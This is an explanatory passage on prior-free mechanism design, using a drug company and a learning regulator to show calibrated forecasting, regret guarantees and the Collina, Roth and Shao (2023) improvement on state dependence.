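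Without a common prior, the company needs another way to decide how lenient a trial can be. Camara and colleagues have it proceed in three steps:

1. Forecast the chance that the next drug is good, using a method that guarantees calibration against any sequence of drugs.
2. Design the trial that would be best if both sides believed this forecast, with a margin in case the regulator's response is only nearly optimal. With a forecast of one third, the trial might recommend 40% of the bad drugs instead of 50%. A recommended drug would then have a 56% chance of being good.
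3. Observe the drug's quality, whether or not the regulator approved it, and repeat.

On the rounds with a forecast of one third, about a third of the drugs are good. A regulator who learns to respond well to each trial therefore ends up acting much as if she believed the forecast, even if she never hears it. The company's average payoff then approaches at least what the best fixed trial would have earned, allowing for how the regulator would have responded to that trial.

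The regulator's learning must satisfy a stronger condition than low external regret. If she can secretly tell good drugs from bad ones, she could use this knowledge after some trials, ignore it after others, and still do as well as any simple rule. One early choice by the company could then change her behaviour permanently. Camara and colleagues rule this out by requiring her to make full use of any information her behaviour reveals, including how she would have behaved if the company had chosen other trials. If she may know more than the company, their guarantee includes a loss that might never disappear.

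Requiring full calibration also makes the method slow when there are many possible states. With *n* states and forecasts on a grid with spacing *δ*, one term in the bound on the company's regret after *T* rounds is of order *nδ*^(1−*n*)/*T*^(1/4). If *δ* is 0.1 and the factors hidden by the order notation are 1, this term falls to 1 after 160,000 rounds with two states and after 10^40 rounds with ten.

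In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) use the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues and require the forecasts to be unbiased only on a limited list of events. This makes the dependence on the number of states exponentially better and allows weaker assumptions about the agent.
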